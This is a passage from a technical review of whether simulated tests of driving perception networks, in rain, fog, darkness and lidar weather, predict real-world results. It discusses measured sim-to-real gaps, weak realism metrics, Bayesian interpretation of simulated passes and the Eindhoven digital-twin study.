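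They include the electronics because light reflected by a drop doesn't always become a false point. It can also raise the background noise enough to hide a dark object near the sensor, or shift the peak from a real object so that the measured distance is slightly wrong. Methods that only add random false points to a clear scan leave out both effects.

Snow also blocks pulses and reflects some of them back, but calculations for round drops fit snowflakes less well because flakes come in many shapes. Road spray differs from these because tires throw water up from a wet road into a dense cloud behind the moving vehicle. The cloud depends on the vehicle's speed and the depth of the water, so neither a visibility nor a rain rate describes it. Exhaust smoke, which Hahner and colleagues mention as a source of similar false points, may be the nearest comparison.

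### How well simulated scans match real ones in clear weather

Most comparisons of simulated and real lidar data leave out bad weather. They are still relevant because a weather model works by modifying a clear scan. If the clear scan has too many points on a distant car, the foggy version probably will too.

Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, using recordings of driverless race cars on an oval track in Las Vegas. They replayed the cars' GPS tracks in a simulator, so that each real scan had a simulated counterpart with the cars in the same places. They trained detectors on either real or simulated scans and tested each detector on both. The table gives one detector's AP, averaged over five training runs, with a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least 70%.

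| Training scans | AP on real scans | AP on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Simulated | 0.38 | 0.97 |

Huch and colleagues focus on how training a detector on simulated instead of real data lowered its score on real scans from 0.52 to 0.38. The top row is the relevant one for a simulated test, since it shows that a detector trained on real scans scored 0.11 higher in simulation than in reality. They attribute this higher score to simulated cars being denser and less noisy than real ones, averaging 251 points per car compared with 219.

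The gap between real and simulated results grows with distance. A detector trained and tested on real scans scored 0.90 for cars within 33 m and 0.16 for cars beyond 67 m. One trained and tested on simulated scans scored 1.00 and 0.89. Because the two detectors were trained on different data, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the test data, but it suggests that distance lowers the score much less in the simulation than on the track.

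Some of the decline on real data comes from errors in the labels, because the GPS and lidar data were not synchronized. Huch and colleagues show one label about 0.8 m out of place. The cars are 4.88 m long, so if a label is off by that much lengthwise, a box that fits the car perfectly overlaps it by only 72%, barely enough to count as correct.

*LiDARsim* came closer to matching real results. A vehicle detector trained on real scans scored 0.752 on real scans and 0.779 on simulated versions of the same scenes, again at 70% overlap. But Manivasagam and colleagues also checked each labeled vehicle, and the detector either found it in both versions or missed it in both for only 86.5% of them. At 50% overlap, the results agreed for 94.7%. The simulator had replaced each vehicle with one of similar size from its library, which may explain part of the disagreement.

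In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, largely the same group (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023) later examined where such disagreements come from. They built simulated copies of 20 short highway recordings and ran the same driving software on the real and simulated scans. To measure agreement, they treated the detector's boxes from the real scan as the correct answers and calculated the AP of its boxes from the simulated scan. A value of 1 means the detector gave the same answers on both, including the same mistakes. They then corrected one flaw of the simulator at a time by copying the relevant points from the real scan.

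| Simulated scans | Difference in AP between real and simulated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles frozen during each scan | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Standard simulator, with moving vehicles | 0.047 | 0.77 |
| Lost returns removed | 0.035 | 0.75 |
| Lost returns removed and distances corrected | 0.009 | 0.93 |

Motion made the largest difference. A scan takes a tenth of a second, during which a car at highway speed moves 3 m. Many simulators ignore this movement. Second and later echoes also mattered, although they made up only about 5% of the points.

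The third row is the most instructive for validating a simulator. Removing exactly the points that the real sensor had lost brought the average scores closer together, but the individual detections agreed slightly less. A developer comparing only AP would have seen this as an improvement. The corrections came from real scans of the same scenes, so the study shows what a simulator needs to reproduce but not how to calculate it. It also reports no tests in different weather.

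### Checks on points and checks on detectors

A developer can also compare the point clouds without running a detector. One common measure is the Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. Another is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of points needed to turn one cloud into the other.

Huch and colleagues tested the Chamfer distance and the earth mover's distance on two modified versions of their simulated scans. Adding a random error of about 2 cm to each distance raised the AP of detectors trained on these scans from 0.38 to 0.42 on real data. Randomly deleting 20% of the points made the detectors slightly worse. The Chamfer distance nevertheless ranked the deletion higher, falling by 1.9%, compared with 0.2% for the added error. The earth mover's distance ranked the versions correctly, but it changed by less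 than 0.1%, too little to guide a developer.

Checks on points are more useful when they focus on the objects the detector has to find. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations* (Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues, 2026) counts the points on a pedestrian or car as it moves away from the sensor. The method calculates the relative error of the simulated count for each meter of distance, then subtracts the average error from 1. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and negative scores are set to 0.

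One study compared a real lidar with three settings of the driving simulator CARLA. The first followed the sensor's data sheet and scored 0.213 for the pedestrian and 0.267 for the car. This setting spread the 128 beams evenly, but the real sensor concentrates 104 of them near the horizon. Copying the real sensor's beam angles raised the scores to 0.559 and 0.709.

Even in the best setting, the simulated number of points on the pedestrian was wrong by an average of 44%. Degenstein and colleagues attribute some of this error to differences between the real and simulated pedestrians. They also used only one recording for each combination. They present the method as an early check for large errors and say the developer still has to test the simulator on the intended task.

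The UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge of 2026 shows how little a general realism score can reveal about detection. Entrants received simulated copies of two intersections, in Hannover and Los Angeles, where real roadside lidars monitor traffic. They had to train detectors only on simulated scans, and the organizers tested the detectors on 50 real scans from each site. Entrants also submitted 50 simulated scans, which received a realism score between 0 and 1.

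In the Hannover track, the entry described in *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (Upganlawar, 2026) scored 0.9126 for realism but only 0.1333 for detection, measured as mean average precision (mAP) over seven classes of road user. The two scores can differ this much because they measure almost unrelated things.

The realism score is the average of four measures of distance between 10,000 points, sampled from all 50 simulated scans combined, and a similar sample of real points. One of the four depends only on nine numbers, which describe the average position of the points and how widely they spread in each direction. Upganlawar found this by reading the scoring program, then shifted and stretched the simulated clouds to bring those numbers closer to the real ones. Upganlawar argues that this corrected a genuine misalignment, since the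 other measures improved or stayed the same, but the shape of a pedestrian still has little effect on the score.

Chen and Kuo (2026) took this further in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* and won the Hannover track. They divided the intersection into small cells and gave each one as many points as real scans had there on average. Only about 29% of the submitted points came from the simulated scans, and the program placed the rest at random within the cells. This raised the realism score from 0.589 to 0.947, while real scans compared with other real scans scored 0.949, so the score could hardly distinguish a cloud of mostly randomly placed points from a real one.

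Individual people have almost no weight in such a score, even though a detector in fog has to find them from the few points they return. According to Chen and Kuo, a real scan in the test contains 50,000 points, and a pedestrian 10 m away typically accounts for 70 of them. After the sampling, that pedestrian contributes on average less than one point per scan.

The low detection score has causes besides the simulated scans. Upganlawar's detector reached an AP of 0.64 for cars, but several rare classes scored close to zero and pulled down the average. Many of the bus labels also seem to be wrong, since only two of the 11 that Upganlawar inspected marked buses.

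In the Los Angeles track, Kumar and Soni's *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) modeled lost returns in particular detail. The real sensor records a beam with no return as a point at the sensor's own position, and such points made up about 31% of the data in the scored area. Kumar and Soni used real scans to estimate how often beams in each direction had no return, and built those rates into their simulated scans. They shared first place, but their largest reported gain came from correcting the tilt of the real sensor, which more than doubled detection accuracy.

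All these detection scores come from detectors trained on simulated scans and tested on real ones. An invariance test does the reverse, so an mAP of 0.1333 doesn't show that a simulated test would give the wrong answer. But the problem with the realism score also applies to testing, so a developer can't use a score of 0.9 as evidence that the simulated returns from a pedestrian are right, in fog or in clear air.

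### Simulated weather compared with measured weather

Haider and colleagues reviewed earlier models of lidar in bad weather and found that most authors had neither quantified their errors nor compared their simulations with real data. In one exception, a model of how much rain weakens the signal stayed within 7.5% of the measurements.

Their own study is the most direct check of simulated rain and fog among those named here. They tested a real lidar, the Blickfeld Cube 1, in a large rain facility in Japan and a fog facility in Germany, and simulated the same sensor under the same conditions. They compared the raw signals, including how much the weather weakened them and how far they stood out from the noise. They also compared the detection rate, false detection rate and distance error of the resulting points. They report that simulation and measurement matched well and that, in both, fog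 degraded the sensor's performance more than rain did.

But the match for rain depended on simulating the mix of drop sizes that an instrument had measured in the facility. Rain simulators usually rely on a textbook formula that gives one mix for each rain rate. Two showers with the same rate can have different drops, so a match in the facility does not guarantee one on the road. For *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022) left a lidar outdoors for a long period and recorded fog, rain, snow and sunlight at the same time. Their data could help because a modeler can compare, say, the number of false points with the measured rain rate.

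Learned weather models have been checked differently. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trained a network to predict the intensity of returns in snow and rain. On an index where 1 means identical patterns, its predictions scored 0.78 for real snow and 0.83 for real rain. The evaluation used only real recordings because there were no matching pairs of simulated and real scans, so it shows that the network can reproduce real intensities but not that it corrects simulated ones. *WeatherGen* (2025) generates whole scans in fog, snow or rain and reports that they resemble real ones more closely than earlier simulators' output does. This resemblance is again measured over the data as a whole, which can reveal little about single objects, as the UrbanTwin scores show.

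Hahner and colleagues added simulated fog to clear lidar scans and found that detectors trained on these scans performed better in real fog. This shows that the simulated fog has something useful in common with real fog. But the finding is about training, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy a given detector loses in simulated fog or in real fog.

None of the studies named here tests whether weather affects a detector equally in simulated and real lidar scans. They compare detector results only in clear weather, and the comparison by Haider and colleagues in rain and fog covers only the lidar points. None of the studies compares simulated road spray with measured spray. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests will have the same outcome. For lidar in fog, even the direction of the error is uncertain. If a simulator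 deletes points where the real sensor produces false ones, the test will miss false obstacles, whereas a simulator that adds false points where the real sensor loses points will cause false alarms.

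## What must be true for a pass in simulation to hold on real data?

An invariance claim about average performance holds on real data only if the simulated sensitivity matches the real sensitivity. Rearranging this requirement gives a condition on the sim-to-real gap.

### The gap must not change with the attribute

Let $S(a)$ be the network's simulated score when the attribute has the value $a$, let $R(a)$ be its real score, and let $g(a) = R(a) - S(a)$ be the gap between them. If $a_0$ stands for dry weather and $a_1$ for rain, then

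$$R(a_1) - R(a_0) = [S(a_1) - S(a_0)] + [g(a_1) - g(a_0)].$$

The real sensitivity equals the simulated sensitivity plus the change in the gap between simulated and real results from one weather condition to the other. A gap of any size cancels if it is the same in both conditions.

The simulation was right about detector B in the first section because the gap was −0.12 in both weathers. A much smaller gap can make the simulated result misleading if it changes with the weather. Suppose a simulator gives a pedestrian detector an AP of 0.80 on dry nights and 0.79 on rainy ones, and the real scores are 0.84 and 0.75. The gap goes from +0.04 to −0.04, so the real sensitivity is −0.01 − 0.08 = −0.09. The detector passes the simulated test but loses about a tenth of its real score in the rain. In general, even if the gap never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the simulated sensitivity can be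 off by as much as $2\varepsilon$.

The identity also shows how strict the simulated test has to be. If the developer will accept a real change of up to 0.05, and the gap changes by at most 0.03, then the simulated change must stay within 0.02. If the gap can change by more than 0.05, even a simulated change of zero doesn't guarantee an acceptable real change.

A study of human drivers provides a measured example. Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, gave 24 drivers a placebo or one of two doses of dronabinol, a medical form of the main active compound in cannabis. Each driver drove on a motorway and then in a simulator. The table shows how much each car weaved within its lane (the standard deviation of its sideways position), with the gap added.

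| Weaving, in cm | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 19.58 | 20.99 | 22.05 |
| Simulator | 20.27 | 21.13 | 23.27 |
| Gap | −0.69 | −0.14 | −1.22 |

The lower dose, 10 mg, added 1.41 cm of weaving on the road and 0.86 cm in the simulator, a difference of 0.55 cm. The effect was statistically significant on the road but not in the simulator, so a simulator-only study would have reported no significant effect of this dose. The higher dose had a detectable effect in both settings.

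Yet a direct test of whether the drug's effect differed between road and simulator found no significant difference either. Veldstra and colleagues caution that such a result can mean there were too few participants. The drivers also always did the road test first, although the drug concentrations in their blood did not differ significantly between the two tests. A developer who compares real and simulated rain can also have too little data to detect a difference. The change in the gap combines four measured scores, so if each has an independent standard error of 0.01, the change has a standard error of 0.02. A nonsignificant result is then compatible with a change of nearly 0.04.

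More simulation does little to reduce that uncertainty. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) separates the difference between a simulated and a real failure rate into sampling error in the simulation, sampling error in the real data, and the simulator's bias. More simulated runs reduce only the first. In the paper's worked example, with 500 real and 2,000 simulated scenarios, the real sample contributes about 86% of the variance.

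### From the average to single scenes

A change in the gap can average zero across scenes even when it is large in every scene. Suppose simulated rain lowers a detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.80 to 0.79 on each of two streets. In real rain, confidence rises to 0.89 on the first street, because the clouds remove a hard shadow, and falls to 0.69 on the second. The real average is 0.79, as in the simulation, but the simulator was wrong by 0.10 on both streets.

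Simulated and real results often agree much better on average than they do scene by scene. In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021), Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues ran one segmentation network on real street images and on synthetic versions of them. A generative network made each synthetic image from the real image's label map, which marks every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The mIoU scores of matching images had a correlation of only 0.40 in a set of 500 pairs and 0.46 in a set of 15,000. For cars and people the correlation was 0.7, which they call surprisingly strong, but it leaves about half of the variation from image to image unexplained.

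A claim about every scene therefore requires that, in each scene $i$, the simulated change plus the largest possible change in that scene's gap stay within the tolerance. One way to bound the change in the gap is to use the network's robustness. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) considers a network whose output stays within a tolerance for every image less than some distance from the simulated one. If a real image of the scene lies within that distance, the network must give nearly the same output on it as on the simulated one.

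The proof is one line long, but the condition is hard to meet. Changes too small for a person to see can alter a network's output, so the safe distance may be tiny. Two photographs of the same wet street taken a second apart probably differ by more than that, because the drops and streaks are in different places.

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) places the condition on the edited image rather than on the network. It treats a photograph as the result of a process $f$ with two inputs. One is $h_d$, the features that the weather causes, such as gray light and reflections. The other is $h_y$, the features that belong to the labeled object, such as a person's outline. An edit can stand in for real rain if

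$$\text{edit}(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(\text{do}(h_d), h_y),$$

where "do" means deliberately changing the weather features and nothing else. In words, editing the dry photograph gives the same image as making it rain and photographing the street again. If this holds exactly, the gap does not change for any network.

To use the condition, the developer has to know everything rain does to an image, which the paper itself calls a strong assumption. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the two inputs as style and content. Rain changes both, since people put up umbrellas and hoods, which change their outlines. Editing only the style may therefore show correctly whether rain alone matters without showing what happens on rainy nights.

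Cheng and colleagues also propose a weaker standard that counts only errors relevant to safety, so a badly drawn pedestrian 200 m from a slow car does not matter. This avoids a good deal of unnecessary precision, but their definition calls a simulated image faithful if at least *one* real image with the same description leads to the same safety concern. A simulated pass on "one pedestrian, rain" would meet that definition if the detector found the pedestrian in one real photograph and failed to in a thousand others. A safety claim requires the detector to succeed on all or nearly all of the real images the description covers.

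A developer can usually ask only that invariance hold on nearly all inputs. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, observe that small differences in the input can change a detector's output so abruptly that the system is practically chaotic. They therefore compare the spread of scores over groups of similar objects instead of matching single images. They also compare real images with other real images to learn how much variation to expect even without simulation.

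### How much a pass should change a developer's belief

In practice the developer knows that the network passed but not how much the gap changes. Bayes' rule shows what the pass is worth. Imagine 100 networks that are invariant to real rain and 100 that are sensitive to it, and suppose that 95 of the invariant ones pass in simulation. If 40 of the sensitive ones pass too, then 95 of the 135 passes are correct:

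$$P(\text{invariant} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.40} \approx 0.70.$$

The pass has raised the developer's belief from 50% to 70%. If only five of the sensitive networks pass, the result is 95%.

The number of sensitive networks that pass matters far more here than the number of invariant ones. If the developer improved the simulator until all 100 invariant networks passed, belief that a passing network is invariant would rise only from 70% to 71%. Halving the number of sensitive networks that pass, from 40 to 20, would raise it to 83%. A simulator's ability to expose sensitive networks therefore matters as much as its realism. One that rendered realistic streets but no rain would pass every network and leave belief at 50%.

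The starting belief also matters. If only one network in five is invariant, a network that passes in the weaker simulator has a 37% chance of being invariant, and one that passes in the stronger simulator has an 83% chance.

The developer can estimate the simulator's power by testing it on networks known to be sensitive on real data, such as ones trained only on dry, sunny images and then checked in real rain. If 20 such networks all fail in simulation, the share of sensitive networks that pass is below about 14% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 such networks, all of which must fail. The known networks must also be sensitive for the same reasons as the one under test, because a simulation that fails every network that cannot cope with darkness may still pass one that cannot cope with drops on the lens.

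Passes on ten simulated streets with the same rain model are weaker evidence than ten independent passes, because all the streets lack whatever the model leaves out. If the passes were independent, two in the weaker simulator would raise belief that the result holds on real data from 50% to 85%, and ten would make it almost certain.

Zhao and colleagues describe a related problem in checking the simulator itself. When failures are rare, a small real sample usually contains none, so a simulator that never produces failures will match it perfectly, whether the simulator is accurate or unable to expose them.

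### Does a failure tell more than a pass?

Whether a simulated failure is more reliable than a simulated pass depends on the simulator's two error rates. The common view that only failures are informative is right for the weaker simulator above, where 60 sensitive and five invariant networks fail, so 92% of the failures are correct, compared with 70% of the passes. If the two error rates were exchanged, 40 invariant networks would fail and only five sensitive ones would pass, so 92% of the passes would be correct, compared with 70% of the failures.

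Starting from even odds, and with a simulator that does better than chance, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass exactly when the simulator passes a larger share of sensitive networks than it fails of invariant ones. A simulator that leaves out effects of the weather tends to pass sensitive networks, so its failures deserve more trust, while one that adds strange artifacts along with the weather tends to fail invariant networks, so its passes deserve more. The common view that failures are stronger evidence is therefore a reasonable default for camera images with simulated rain that is incomplete but free of artifacts. It is unsafe for lidar in fog, where the direction of the simulator's error is unknown.

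*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated 1,294 versions of a scene in which a pedestrian hesitates in front of a turning car, and about 2% were unsafe. It then repeated seven of them on a track with a real car and a dummy. Five of the eight track runs of tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe, including one collision, while 14 of the 15 runs of tests that had passed were safe. The low rate of unsafe cases in the simulations complicates the comparison between these results.

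Passes in simulation held in the real tests 93% of the time, and failures 63%. But if unsafe runs are about as rare in reality as in the simulation, nearly every randomly chosen test would be safe anyway, so a pass barely changes the estimated risk, while a failure raises it from about 2% to 63%. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose some passing tests that were close to failing ones. They traced only one of the six unsafe runs to perception, where the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the other five to errors in prediction and planning.

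One genuine failure disproves the claim that rain *never* hides a pedestrian, while no number of passes can prove it. A failure also gives the developer a particular scene to stage on a track, whereas a pass doesn't show where to look. A genuine failure isn't necessarily important, though. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

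Zhao and colleagues call for fidelity measures that treat the two errors differently, since false alarms may be tolerable and missed hazards are "catastrophic". Because the consequences differ, a developer should demand much stronger evidence before accepting a pass, though this doesn't make simulated failures more accurate.

### How a sensitive network can pass, and how to notice

The simulator may leave out an effect that changes a cue the network relies on. For example, a detector may find people at night partly by the contrast between their legs and the dark road. A wet road reflects headlights and removes that contrast. If the simulator adds rain streaks but leaves the asphalt dry, the contrast remains and the detector passes. The developer can check for this by editing the suspected cue in real dry photographs, here by brightening the road around people's feet. If detections drop, the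 simulator has to reproduce the reflections before a pass is evidence that the detector works in real rain.

Elmquist and colleagues' method also lists real objects that have no simulated counterpart in a similar setting. If 100 real objects have a match and 10,000 don't, the simulation has tested very little. But the method compares the positions and outlines of labeled objects, so it can reveal a missing type of scene but not a missing reflection.

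Simulated weather can also contain every effect but be too mild. In the cannabis study, the simulator revealed the effect of the higher dose but not the lower one, and simulated rain that is too weak could likewise hide an effect that real rain has. One check is to measure the same quantity in real and simulated rain, such as the contrast of a road sign at 50 m. Another is to increase the simulated rain until networks with a known sensitivity fail. If they never do, the problem lies in the simulation. A pass at twice the expected rain rate is a good answer to this concern, as long as the simulator includes the relevant effects and the harm grows steadily with the rate.

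Rendering artifacts are harder to spot because they can bias the result in either direction. Unnaturally sharp edges may keep a rendered pedestrian easy to detect in rain that would hide a real one, while an odd pattern of streaks may cause errors in a network that handles real rain well. Rosenzweig and colleagues looked for such effects by training a second program on 35 measurements of each region their network had marked, such as its size and the network's uncertainty along its border. The program easily distinguished regions in real images from those in synthetic ones, and in the smaller set it relied mostly on the border measurements. This was true even of classes with similar scores on both kinds of image. If such a program relies on the borders, the developer can soften them in the dry and rainy renderings and see whether the verdict changes.

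A detector can also pass because its score is already very low. If its AP is 0.08 on simulated dry nights and 0.05 in simulated rain, the drop of 0.03 may be within the tolerance, even though the detector has lost more than a third of its score. Its AP could not have dropped by more than 0.08 in any weather. To fix this, the test can require a minimum dry score and also report the relative drop, or it can count only people the detector found in the dry scene.

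The opposite problem arises when simulated people are too easy to detect. Suppose that rain lowers the detector's confidence by 0.14 in both simulated and real data, and that the detector reports a person at 0.50 or above. A simulated pedestrian falls from 0.99 to 0.85 and is still detected, while a real one falls from 0.60 to 0.46 and is missed. In simulation, the effect of rain is visible only in the confidence values, because the pedestrian is detected with or without it.

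Finally, the network may have been trained on data from the same simulator. In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) matched rocks in photographs of a mock lunar surface with the same rocks in two simulated versions, which used different formulas for how the ground reflects light. For each rock, they measured how well the detector's box overlapped the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then averaged the differences in overlap between matching rocks.

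| Detector trained on | Photographs vs. version 1 | Photographs vs. version 2 | Version 1 vs. version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.23 | 0.32 | not reported |
| Version 1 | 0.38 | not reported | 0.05 |
| Version 2 | not reported | 0.46 | 0.03 |

The detectors trained in simulation behaved almost identically in the two versions and very differently on photographs. Agreement between two simulators is therefore poor evidence of transfer for such networks, at least when the simulators share most of their scene, as these did. The gap between photographs and version 1 was also larger for the detector trained on version 1 than for the one trained on photographs. The obvious check is to run the same test on a network trained on real data. If it fails where the simulator-trained network passes, that network may have passed because it was familiar with simulated data, and only real data can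 settle the matter.

The table also shows that the gap depends on both the network and the simulator. Cheng and colleagues found the same when they adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of synthetic images to make three detectors err on the same objects as in 90 real photographs. The best setting was different for each detector. A measured gap may therefore change after the developer retrains the network. It may also change in new scenes. Cheng and colleagues assume that it doesn't, but they leave testing this to later work.

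### Theory of transfer under domain randomization

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the main theoretical guarantee on how well training in randomized simulations carries over to reality. It covers control policies, which choose a robot's actions step by step to collect a reward. The simulator is a set of possible environments that differ in settings such as friction, and training finds the policy with the best average reward over all of them. The paper bounds how much less reward that policy collects in the real environment than the best possible policy there.

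Over $H$ steps, the loss grows no faster than about $\sqrt{H}$, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer, even without real training data. If the set of environments is finite and they are clearly distinct, the loss grows only as $(\log H)^3$.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The real environment is one of those in the simulator's set.
- The robot can get from any state to any other in a limited expected number of steps. Without this, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, which is as bad as possible.
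- Training finds the best policy that uses memory of what has happened so far.
- The set of environments is finite, or it varies smoothly.

The first assumption is the hardest to justify for rain, because it fails if the simulator has no setting for a real effect such as lens drops. Memory matters because the policy uses its early steps to identify its environment and then adapts, but a detector that processes each image separately has no early steps to use. The theorem also bounds a loss of reward, whereas an invariance test compares two weather conditions. It therefore does not show that a randomized test in simulation correctly predicts whether a perception network is invariant on real data.

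Wide ranges have a drawback even for control. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), Chen and colleagues' bound grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidate environments, so doubling the number makes the bound more than eight times as large. The paper instead studies fitting the random ranges to recordings from the real system, which requires real data before training begins.

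*SPiDR* (2025) gives a counterexample for safety, in which a policy must keep its accumulated cost, which can measure unsafe behavior, below a fixed limit. Of the two available actions, the more rewarding one exceeds the limit in the real environment. Domain randomization always selects that action, however the developer weights the simulated environments and even if all of them are arbitrarily close to reality.

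Invariance tests also have a fixed limit, the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.050 and the score drops by 0.049 in simulation, a drop just 0.002 larger on real data turns the pass into a failure.

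## Do detectors react alike in real scenes and their simulated copies?

A developer has to measure the sim-to-real gap to find out whether it changes with an attribute. The most direct way is to build a simulated copy of a real scene (a digital twin) and run the same detector on both. One such pair gives the gap in only one condition, so checking a sensitivity measured in simulation takes four sets of images, with the real scene and its copy each in two conditions. Complete sets of four are rare, even though simulated copies are common.

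### One intersection in four conditions

One of these rare examples is *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024), from the Dutch research organization TNO. The researchers filmed an intersection in Eindhoven with a fixed camera, by day and at night, in dry weather and in rain. They labeled the vehicles in 60 frames from each of the four videos. They rebuilt the intersection in a game engine and rendered 1,000 frames per condition, with cars and trucks placed at random in the lanes. Only street lamps and headlights lit the night scenes. For rain, they adjusted the color and shininess of the ground until its reflections resembled those in the videos.

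They tested a small detector, YOLOv8n, and a larger one, YOLOv8l, both trained on ordinary photographs. The table gives AP, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least 25%.

| Condition | YOLOv8l, real | YOLOv8l, simulated | YOLOv8n, real | YOLOv8n, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
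| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Subtracting one row from another gives the sensitivities.

| Change | YOLOv8l, real | YOLOv8l, simulated | YOLOv8n, real | YOLOv8n, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain added by day | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Day to night, dry | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Rain added at night | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.11 | +0.02 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, both detectors pass the daytime rain test in simulation and in reality. Both fail the darkness test in simulation but pass it in reality, so the simulated result is a false alarm. The simulation also misses a sensitivity to rain at night. The larger detector loses 0.15 on real images but gains 0.03 on simulated ones, so a developer relying on the simulation would record a pass for the change that does the most harm in reality.

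Yet on rainy nights the larger detector's two scores almost match, at 0.61 and 0.59. The gap between them is 0.20 on dry nights but 0.02 on rainy ones, and this change of 0.18 is the error in the simulated sensitivity to rain at night. Comparing dry days with rainy nights would also have made the simulation look accurate, with a drop of 0.18 in reality and 0.14 in simulation, because the errors for darkness and rain nearly cancel.

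The share of missed vehicles supports the same conclusion. In real frames, the larger detector missed 22% of vehicles on the dry night and 35% on the rainy night, compared with 37% and 33% in simulated frames. Fokkinga and colleagues observe that the detector often missed distant cars in the simulated night, which may already have hidden the vehicles that real rain hides. The simulated rain may also have been too simple, since it consisted of reflections on the ground, without the drops in the air or on the lens that can blur a real image.

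The real scores also show why a developer should test attributes in combination. For the larger detector, rain did not lower the score by day, and darkness alone lowered it by 0.03. Adding the two effects predicts a score of 0.76 on a rainy night, but the actual score was 0.61.

However, the real dataset is small. The 60 frames from the dry night contain 201 labeled vehicles, and the frames from the rainy night contain 213. If each vehicle were an independent trial, the 13-point rise in misses would have a standard error of about 4 points. But a car waiting at a red light can appear in several frames. If every car appeared in four frames, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the rise could be due to chance.

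The traffic also changed with the weather. The two night videos started 45 minutes apart and the two daytime ones seven hours apart, and the labeled vehicles fell from 461 in dry daylight to 332 in daytime rain. Part of the apparent effect of rain may therefore come from different cars in different places. The simulated traffic hardly varied between conditions, but it had a larger share of trucks than any of the videos, and the detectors often missed trucks or labeled them as cars. Both detectors show the same pattern, but this is weak confirmation because they were tested on the same recordings and simulator. The Eindhoven results show how a simulated test could be wrong in either direction, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the error's size.

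### Labels can create a gap

Fokkinga and colleagues ran the same detectors on the five KITTI videos and their copies in Virtual KITTI 2, using only the copies in the original weather.

| Scene | YOLOv8l, real | YOLOv8l, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded urban street | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Urban road and busy intersection | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Busy intersection, camera mostly still | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 |
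| Highway | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The scores average 0.68 and 0.65 over the five scenes, but they differ by 0.12 on the crowded street. Differences in labeling probably account for much of that gap. People labeled the real videos by hand and left out many partly hidden cars, whereas the game engine labels every car in view, including some that a person can barely see. Fokkinga and colleagues removed simulated boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high, but the crowded street still has 5,327 labeled vehicles in the simulated frames and 2,898 in the real ones.

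By these labels, the detector misses 12% of the vehicles in the real video and 32% in the copy. Some cars in the real video are unlabeled, so when the detector finds one, its correct box counts as a false detection. The detector made 3,028 apparent false detections on the real street and 913 on the simulated one. On the forest road, both versions have 1,413 labels, but the copy leaves out some of the real cars. For example, one real frame shows at least five cars, while its copy shows only three.

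A labeling difference that is the same in all weather cancels out of the sensitivity. But a person labeling a dark or rainy frame may miss a distant car that would be obvious by day, while the game engine still labels it. The real night then seems easier than it was, which could explain part of the false alarm at Eindhoven. A developer can reduce the problem by applying one rule to both the real and simulated versions, such as counting only vehicles that are above a certain size and at least half visible.

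Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a check that needs no labels. They compared how a detector's confidence depends on a vehicle's vertical position in real and simulated images, since that position indicates the vehicle's distance from the camera. By day at Eindhoven, position explained 27% of the variation in the larger detector's confidence on real frames but only 4% on simulated ones, although its AP scores on the two sets were fairly close. Such a comparison can reveal that a simulation differs from reality, but not whether the difference affects a test result. Fokkinga and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a way to validate simulated test data without real data.

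### Similar scores can hide different errors

Rosenzweig and colleagues avoided the labeling problem in 2021 by generating each synthetic image from the labels of a real one. They found a correlation of 0.7 between the real and synthetic scores for cars and people, but this is weaker evidence of invariance than it seems. Some images are harder than others for reasons unrelated to rendering, such as how small or crowded the people are, and the synthetic copies inherit these from the labels. The correlation across images can therefore be high even if the copies get the effect of light or weather wrong. It would also stay the same if every synthetic score were halved.

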